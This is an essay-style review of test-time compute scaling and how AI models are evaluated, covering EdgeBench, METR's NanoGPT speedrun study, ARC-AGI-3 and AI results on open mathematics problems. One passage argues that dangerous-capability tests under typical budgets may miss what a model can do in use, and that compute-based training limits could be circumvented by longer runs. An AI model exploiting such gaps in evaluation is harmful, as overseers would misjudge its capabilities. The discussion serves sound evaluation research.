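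However, models must often fail on longer tasks for reasons other than running out of tokens, such as making a mistake they don't recover from. The larger budget was 20 times the smaller one, which under the power law should be enough for tasks at least 20 times as long, but the horizons grew only six- or sevenfold.

AISI's post also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. It does not say how many of these reversals would occur by chance. If any are real, a model's quality is not a single quantity that rises with each generation, and the older model's exchange rate on those tasks is below 1.

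### Noam Brown's case for curves

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped develop its reasoning models, argues that developers should stop summarising a model with one score per benchmark. In the No Priors podcast episode *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (June 2026), he gave the example of GPT-5.5. Its published scores were only a few points above GPT-5.4's, and people doubted at first that it was much better. Brown said the comparison hid the improvement because GPT-5.4 had thought for much longer at its maximum setting, and that GPT-5.5 was far ahead when thinking time was equal.

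This example is mostly about efficiency, the part of progress that McFadyen and colleagues found least consistent. A newer benchmark, *DeltaScience* (2026), has similar results for agents working on scientific problems. Higher-scoring agents tended to finish sooner. GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra took about 35 and 42 minutes on a typical task, while lower-ranked systems took between two and five hours, much of it spent on unproductive retries. The number of tokens an agent wrote had almost no relation to its score. The weaker systems did not catch up by working longer, though comparing different models can't show what extra time would do for any one of them.

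Brown says that comparing models by running each one until its score stops rising worked for GPT-3, which could do little more with $10 million than with $10, but that current models in suitable software can improve for weeks. That leaves testers to either fix a budget and state it or plot the score against compute. Most published results currently do neither. Of the 61 sources McFadyen and colleagues examined for their benchmarks, including developers' announcements and leaderboards, 42 did not give a token budget.

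METR makes the more limited claim that curves are needed only where scores keep rising with budget. Where a curve levels off early, as on HealthBench, a single score at a reasonable budget is enough. Curves are harder to measure than they look, because the budget for an attempt may have to cover experiments as well as tokens, and checking the score partway through a run can take a lot of resources.

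Brown thinks the argument matters most for safety. AI companies have policies to test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if a model has them. Most of these policies do not specify how much compute the tests should allow. In *RL for LLMs* (2026), lecture slides for a Stanford course, Brown puts the typical budget below $100, while a government could easily spend $10 million. A model that stays below a policy's threshold in testing might therefore cross it in use. In a July talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposed that benchmarks and safety policies should account for realistic high-compute use.

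The slides suggest projecting results at large budgets from cheaper tests. They also point out that an expensive result today is an early sign of what will soon be cheap, since something that costs $1 million now might cost $100 a year later. How well projection works depends on what the tester wants to know. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations apart with only 20 runs of up to 1 million tokens, while their full evaluation took five runs on each of 107 tasks at 50 million tokens. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, which is what a tester concerned about one dangerous task needs to know.

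Some proposed rules set thresholds on training compute instead of capabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has proposed banning training runs above 10^24 operations. If thinking time could fully replace training, developers could get around such a rule by running a permitted model for longer. Ruiloba Portilla, who did the research on a fellowship at that institute, concludes that the thresholds would still work. On GPQA, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that each tenfold reduction in training compute requires about 25 times as many tokens, but these two figures give a ratio of 14. If the ratio held over three tenfold reductions, a model trained with 10^24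 operations would need between 3,000 and 16,000 times as many tokens to match one trained with 10^27. Ruiloba Portilla expects scores to level off long before token use reaches that level.

The evidence for that levelling off is weaker than the evidence for the exchange rate. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns in every period, but returns per token also diminish when a score rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of tokens, as AISI reported for its security tests. On such a curve, an extra token adds a tenth as much at 10 million tokens as at 1 million, but the score keeps rising. The analysis also compares different models that happened to use different numbers of tokens, so when the models that used the most score lower, it may be because they are worse models. Testing whether one model has reached its limit requires giving that model more compute. Brown thinks this could mean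 a run of weeks or months for current models, and according to the slides, the only way to know for certain what a model can do in a month is to run it for a month.

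## Runs lasting days on research problems

A month-long run is worth paying for only if the model is still making progress in the fourth week. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) argues that AI companies have only recently begun to build models that can use far more compute on a task than they ever used in training.

### Budgets beyond those in training

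Suppose a model's longest chain of thought during reinforcement learning was 100,000 tokens. In one kind of scaling, extra tokens raise the model's score only up to about that length. In the other, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation, the score keeps rising at a million or a billion tokens, although the model was never trained at such lengths.

One huge practice task would distort a definition based on the longest task, since a model learns little from a single example. Tillman therefore chooses a size N such that 99% of the training compute went into tasks that each used N or less. He then describes extrapolation with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which the score stops rising. (It is an amount of compute, unlike the ceilings discussed so far, which are scores.) The slope compares the gain beyond N with the gain that the earlier trend would predict. If f is a curve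 fitted to the scores below N, the slope at a larger budget x is the number p for which

score at x = f(N) + p × (f(x) − f(N)).

For example, if a model scores 50 at N after gaining 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, it would score 70 at 100 × N if the trend continued. Its slope is 0.5 if it actually scores 60 there, and 0 if it still scores 50, which would mean the extra time has not helped.

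Tillman puts early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 in the limited group. He thinks companies began to master extrapolation only in the year before he wrote, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects the highest ceilings in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where a model can check its progress. He suspects that some ceilings are a thousand to a million times N, or don't exist.

Outsiders can't test this directly, because they don't know how companies divided compute among training tasks. The indirect evidence is mixed. Ruiloba Portilla found that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, which fits Tillman's account, but also that scores levelled off in every period. Runs lasting many hours are a better test.

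### Twelve hours on EdgeBench

In *EdgeBench* (2026), a team at ByteDance gave agents 134 tasks that had taken human experts 57 hours on average. The tasks include writing machine-checked proofs, rebuilding large programs, reproducing scientific analyses and learning complicated games. An agent has at least 12 hours per task, during which it can test its work locally and submit versions to a hidden judge, which returns a score or comments. The team collected about 38,000 hours of runs, including three 12-hour runs per task by each of five models. The table shows the models' average best scores so far in a run, out of 100.

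| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.0 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

GPT-5.4 took 12 hours to reach the score that Opus 4.8 reached in about two, a ratio of nearly 6. Interpolating between the figures gives ratios for models with closer scores. Compared with Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 took about 1.5 times as long to reach GPT-5.5's four-hour score and 1.9 times as long to reach its 12-hour score. For DeepSeek's model against GLM-5.1, the ratio rose from 1.7 to 2.7 over the same period. But between GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 it stayed at 1.7 or 1.8, as it would if the two models differed only in speed.

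The table also shows that the better models gained more from doubling their time when they started from nearly equal scores. GPT-5.4 had 36.5 points after six hours, and doubling its time added 2.8. GPT-5.5 had 36.8 after two hours, and doubling its time added 5.3. Opus 4.8 started slightly higher, at 39.0, and gained 6.7. However, GPT-5.4 may have scored lower than it otherwise would have, because its service was less available in the second half of the experiment.

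Hours are a rough measure of thinking, since models generate text at different speeds. The models also ran in different software, and Opus 4.8 had a context window of 1 million tokens, while GPT-5.5 had about 256,000. On 42 of the tasks, the ByteDance team also tested Opus with a 200,000-token window. The larger window raised its score by 4.4 points at 12 hours, which is more than Opus's lead over GPT-5.5 in the table. Some of the apparent difference in quality between the models may therefore come from the size of their context windows.

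### Why the average curve is smooth

The ByteDance team fitted each model's average score with a curve in elapsed time t:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β).

S_max is the score at which the fitted curve levels off, t_mid is the time the model takes to reach half of that score, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. With β = 1, for example, a model that reached half its maximum after one hour would reach 80% of it after four hours and 91% after ten. The fit was extremely close for all five models, and it stayed close in 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks. A curve fitted to only the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12-hour average to within about a point.

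To explain the shape, the team imagines a task as a network of small achievements, in which each one makes its neighbours easier to reach. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains. If x is the share already achieved, the rate of progress is then proportional to x × (1 − x). The team also assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the number of things to search, so that equal steps of progress take equal multiples of time. Solving the resulting equation,

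dx / d(log t) = β × x × (1 − x),

gives the curve above.

The close fit is weaker support for this theory than it seems. A best-so-far score cannot fall, and averaging over hundreds of runs smooths out irregularities, so a flexible S-shaped curve was likely to fit well. Three other S-shaped curves, based on different theories, fitted almost as well. Scores on individual tasks did not follow the average curve and often stayed flat for long stretches before jumping suddenly. The team says S_max describes what a model can attain within the fitted range and need not be an absolute limit, so it is poor evidence of a ceiling. GLM-5.1 was still gaining about 4.5 points with each doubling of its time at the end of 12 hours.

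### One long run or several short ones

On METR's older research tasks, many short runs worked better than one long run because agents soon got stuck. EdgeBench gave the opposite result with a newer model. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 when it worked continuously for 12 hours, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts scored 36.1 on average. The continuous run kept its files and feedback record, whereas each separate attempt started with nothing, so the difference comes from building on earlier work.

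For example, GPT-5.5 was asked to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 versions in 12 hours and raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0, though only 27 versions improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The largest gain came in the fifth hour, when feedback on the separate parts of the score showed that its estimates of the two black holes' speed and distance were the main weakness, and the agent worked only on those.

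A long run isn't always the better choice. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) cites one study in which the better choice depended on the model, and another in which the gains from continuing a session eventually fell below those from starting a new one. The paper itself finds that when agents decide when to stop, their scores may level off because they gave up rather than because they reached the limit of their ability. In three selected runs from one of the studies it cites, preventing agents from stopping raised their scores by 7% to 25%.

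Using more agents seems to help only a little. *Avalon-M1* (2026) compares a single agent with organisations in which a chief agent hires others, across 784 runs on 49 EdgeBench tasks. The best organisation overtook the single agent after about 24 minutes of estimated working time, but the final differences were small.

To compare model generations, the ByteDance team picked 18 tasks on which all the models made about equally good first attempts, then measured how much each model improved its work in two hours. The improvement grew about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Newer models didn't consistently submit more versions, but a larger share of their versions were improvements. This is direct evidence that a better model improves its work much more in two hours, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5-Codex could have matched GPT-5.5's improvement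 in two days.

### The budget at which people become the better buy

METR compared what progress costs agents and people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy in the shortest time on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record, METR put the human cost of recent progress at about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, per 1% gain in speed.

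An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a person would make equal progress, with the agent being better value below that budget and the person above it. METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 and five days to improve on a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, seemed to make progress, but repeated timing showed that they had only selected measurements that were favorable by chance. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept finding improvements into the thousands of dollars, and each doubling of spending added a roughly equal amount. This fits Tillman's view that models have only recently been able to keep improving beyond the budgets used in their training, though nobody outside the companies knows how large those budgets were.

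The gains were still small. Opus 4.8 finished about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, whereas $10,000 of human work should buy a speedup of about 4%. Opus's horizon was $3,300 and GPT-5.5's was $2,300. These figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1% speedup costs people $1,000, Opus's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs them $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

METR explains the pattern by analogy with picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks quickly at first and then runs out of apples, and sending it back to the same tree doesn't help. The agents' behavior supports this. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them small changes to the same few settings. The contest's maintainer called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs", though one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way of loading data, was the kind of thing people contribute.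 The human contributors also spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one of them said that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. If so, a larger budget mainly lets a model make more attempts at the kinds of idea it already has.

But the experiment tested thinking time less than its budget suggests. Experiments on rented chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs, so a $10,000 run may have included only $1,000 to $3,000 of thinking. METR considers its set-up inefficient, but doubts that a cheaper one would have raised the largest speed-up the agents found. The result is also already old, because Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 have come out since the models in the study, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out. By November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were describing such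 abilities as increasingly hard to measure.

### A better memory and a better model on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 games can be used to compare improving a model with improving the conditions in which it thinks. In the spring of 2026 the best models could hardly play them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. This still low score puzzled its makers, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known open problem in mathematics.

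OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of Sol's difficulty to the official software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each turn. This is the kind of memory limit that Bostrom described for a sped-up mind. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

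The model was the same and it thought less, so neither model quality nor thinking time in the usual sense explains the gain. The difference was that one thought could build on another. A chart of Sol's score against its token use would have shown the better score at the smaller budget.

Changing the model had an effect of similar size. In July 2026 Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2%, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize credits better logical reasoning. The gain was 29 points, compared with 25 for OpenAI. The ratios differ more, at twentyfold and threefold, but ratios mean little when a score starts near zero. Sol's 38.3% cannot simply be ranked above Opus 5's 30.2%, because OpenAI's result was on the public games under its own settings. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, told The Decoder that such differences are acceptable "as long as the settings and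 the cost are clearly reported."

GPT-6 Astra now holds the record, at almost 100% with its reasoning preserved. Its results with the software that carries forward only the model's own notes are more useful for comparing it with Sol. With that software, Astra scored 35.2% even with reasoning turned off, more than four times Sol's official score. That is a large gain in quality, although Astra still wrote notes between moves and the run cost $49,791, the most of any of its runs.

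Thinking more at each step can also cost less overall. According to ARC Prize's figures, running Astra with the notes-only software cost $48,090 at medium effort and $26,098 at max, while the score rose from 38.6% to 62.7%. A model that understands a game sooner needs fewer moves to finish it. With its reasoning preserved, Astra at max effort took fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

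### Solving open problems in mathematics

The most striking results have come from mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On a suitably scaled square grid, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs cannot exceed n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many n, the model's construction has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

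The grid works because its points correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, and these numbers factorise in ways that produce many equal distances. The model replaced these numbers with more elaborate number systems that have more symmetries. Specialists already knew the tools for showing that such systems exist, but hadn't expected those tools to matter for this problem.

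According to OpenAI, the model was general-purpose, with no special training in mathematics and no software to guide its search. OpenAI had given it a collection of Erdős's problems. After mathematicians had checked the proof, the company ran its models on the problem again with different amounts of test-time compute and plotted how often they succeeded. Because every run used the same problem, the effect of thinking longer isn't confused with that of doing larger tasks. But one of OpenAI's models had already solved this problem, so the curve is weak evidence of how much extra time would help with the rest of the collection.

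Mathematicians credited the model with both persistence and insight. Few had looked for a counterexample, and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* notes that those few would have been unlikely to pursue such a tedious construction without some hint that it would work. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto said that AI systems can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians". Another number theorist, Arul Shankar, thought the proof showed both original ideas and the ability to carry them out. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a companion paper by mathematicians, one contributor says that several colleagues give reasons why AI tools may be better than people at finding such a construction. These comparisons with people don't show whether an older model, run for as long, would have found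 it.

One later experiment comes close to testing that. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), researchers gave the problem to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a publicly available model, without internet access and inside software that coordinates many agents. The software ran for 15 rounds, passing partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. The resulting 22-page draft contained the central structure of OpenAI's solution.

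This suggests that a public model, with enough organised effort, can get much of the way to the result that OpenAI's internal model reached without such help. Two things weaken the comparison. The researchers describe the draft as "pursuing" the bound, which is less than a checked proof. They also ran the experiment after the conjecture had been disproved. If anything in the set-up pointed the agents towards a counterexample, it removed one of the main obstacles mathematicians had faced for 80 years.

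AI systems settled far more famous questions in the autumn of 2026. They proved the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about how long a basic problem in logic takes to solve. To use such proofs as evidence about thinking time, we would need to know the budget, the number of failed runs, how much people guided the work, and how an earlier model did under the same conditions.

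*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) provides such a comparison for less famous problems. Five models each made one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two. It proved one and disproved the other with a counterexample, which took 15 hours and $218. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, settled none.

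Two successes is a small sample, but if all five models had been equally capable, the chance of both going to Astra would have been only about 4%. The budgets were equal only in a loose sense, because OpenAI hadn't yet set a price for Astra and the testers calculated its spending at Sol's rates. The results also don't show that Astra can't settle the other 66 conjectures, since every one of those attempts was still running when it reached the $300 limit. With a budget of thousands of dollars per problem, an internal model might settle several more of them, and so might Sol.

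### Better base models in the same months

While companies were giving their models longer to think, the base models, which haven't yet been trained to reason, were also improving unusually fast. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its base models, measured on the company's own code, in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

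Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the probability that a model gives to the correct next token rose on average by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterwards. The steeper line must be fitted to only some of the 13 models, so its exact slope is uncertain.

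The improvement appears before the model writes any chain of thought, so it is a gain in quality by any definition. It also coincides with most of the achievements above. OpenAI's model disproved the unit-distance conjecture three months after the break in the trend, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and the Erdős conjectures came later. We can't credit these results to longer thinking alone, even where the runs lasted for days, because a better base model makes fewer mistakes per step and produces better initial ideas, both of which make a long run more productive.

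Pretraining loss doesn't capture all of the change in quality either. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two models from OpenAI's data, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability scale. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to reason at length. The 2026 models combine better base models, more of this training and larger budgets. To separate the effects of the three, a company could take a base model from before February 2026, give it the newest reinforcement learning, and run it on the Erdős conjectures for as long as Astra ran.
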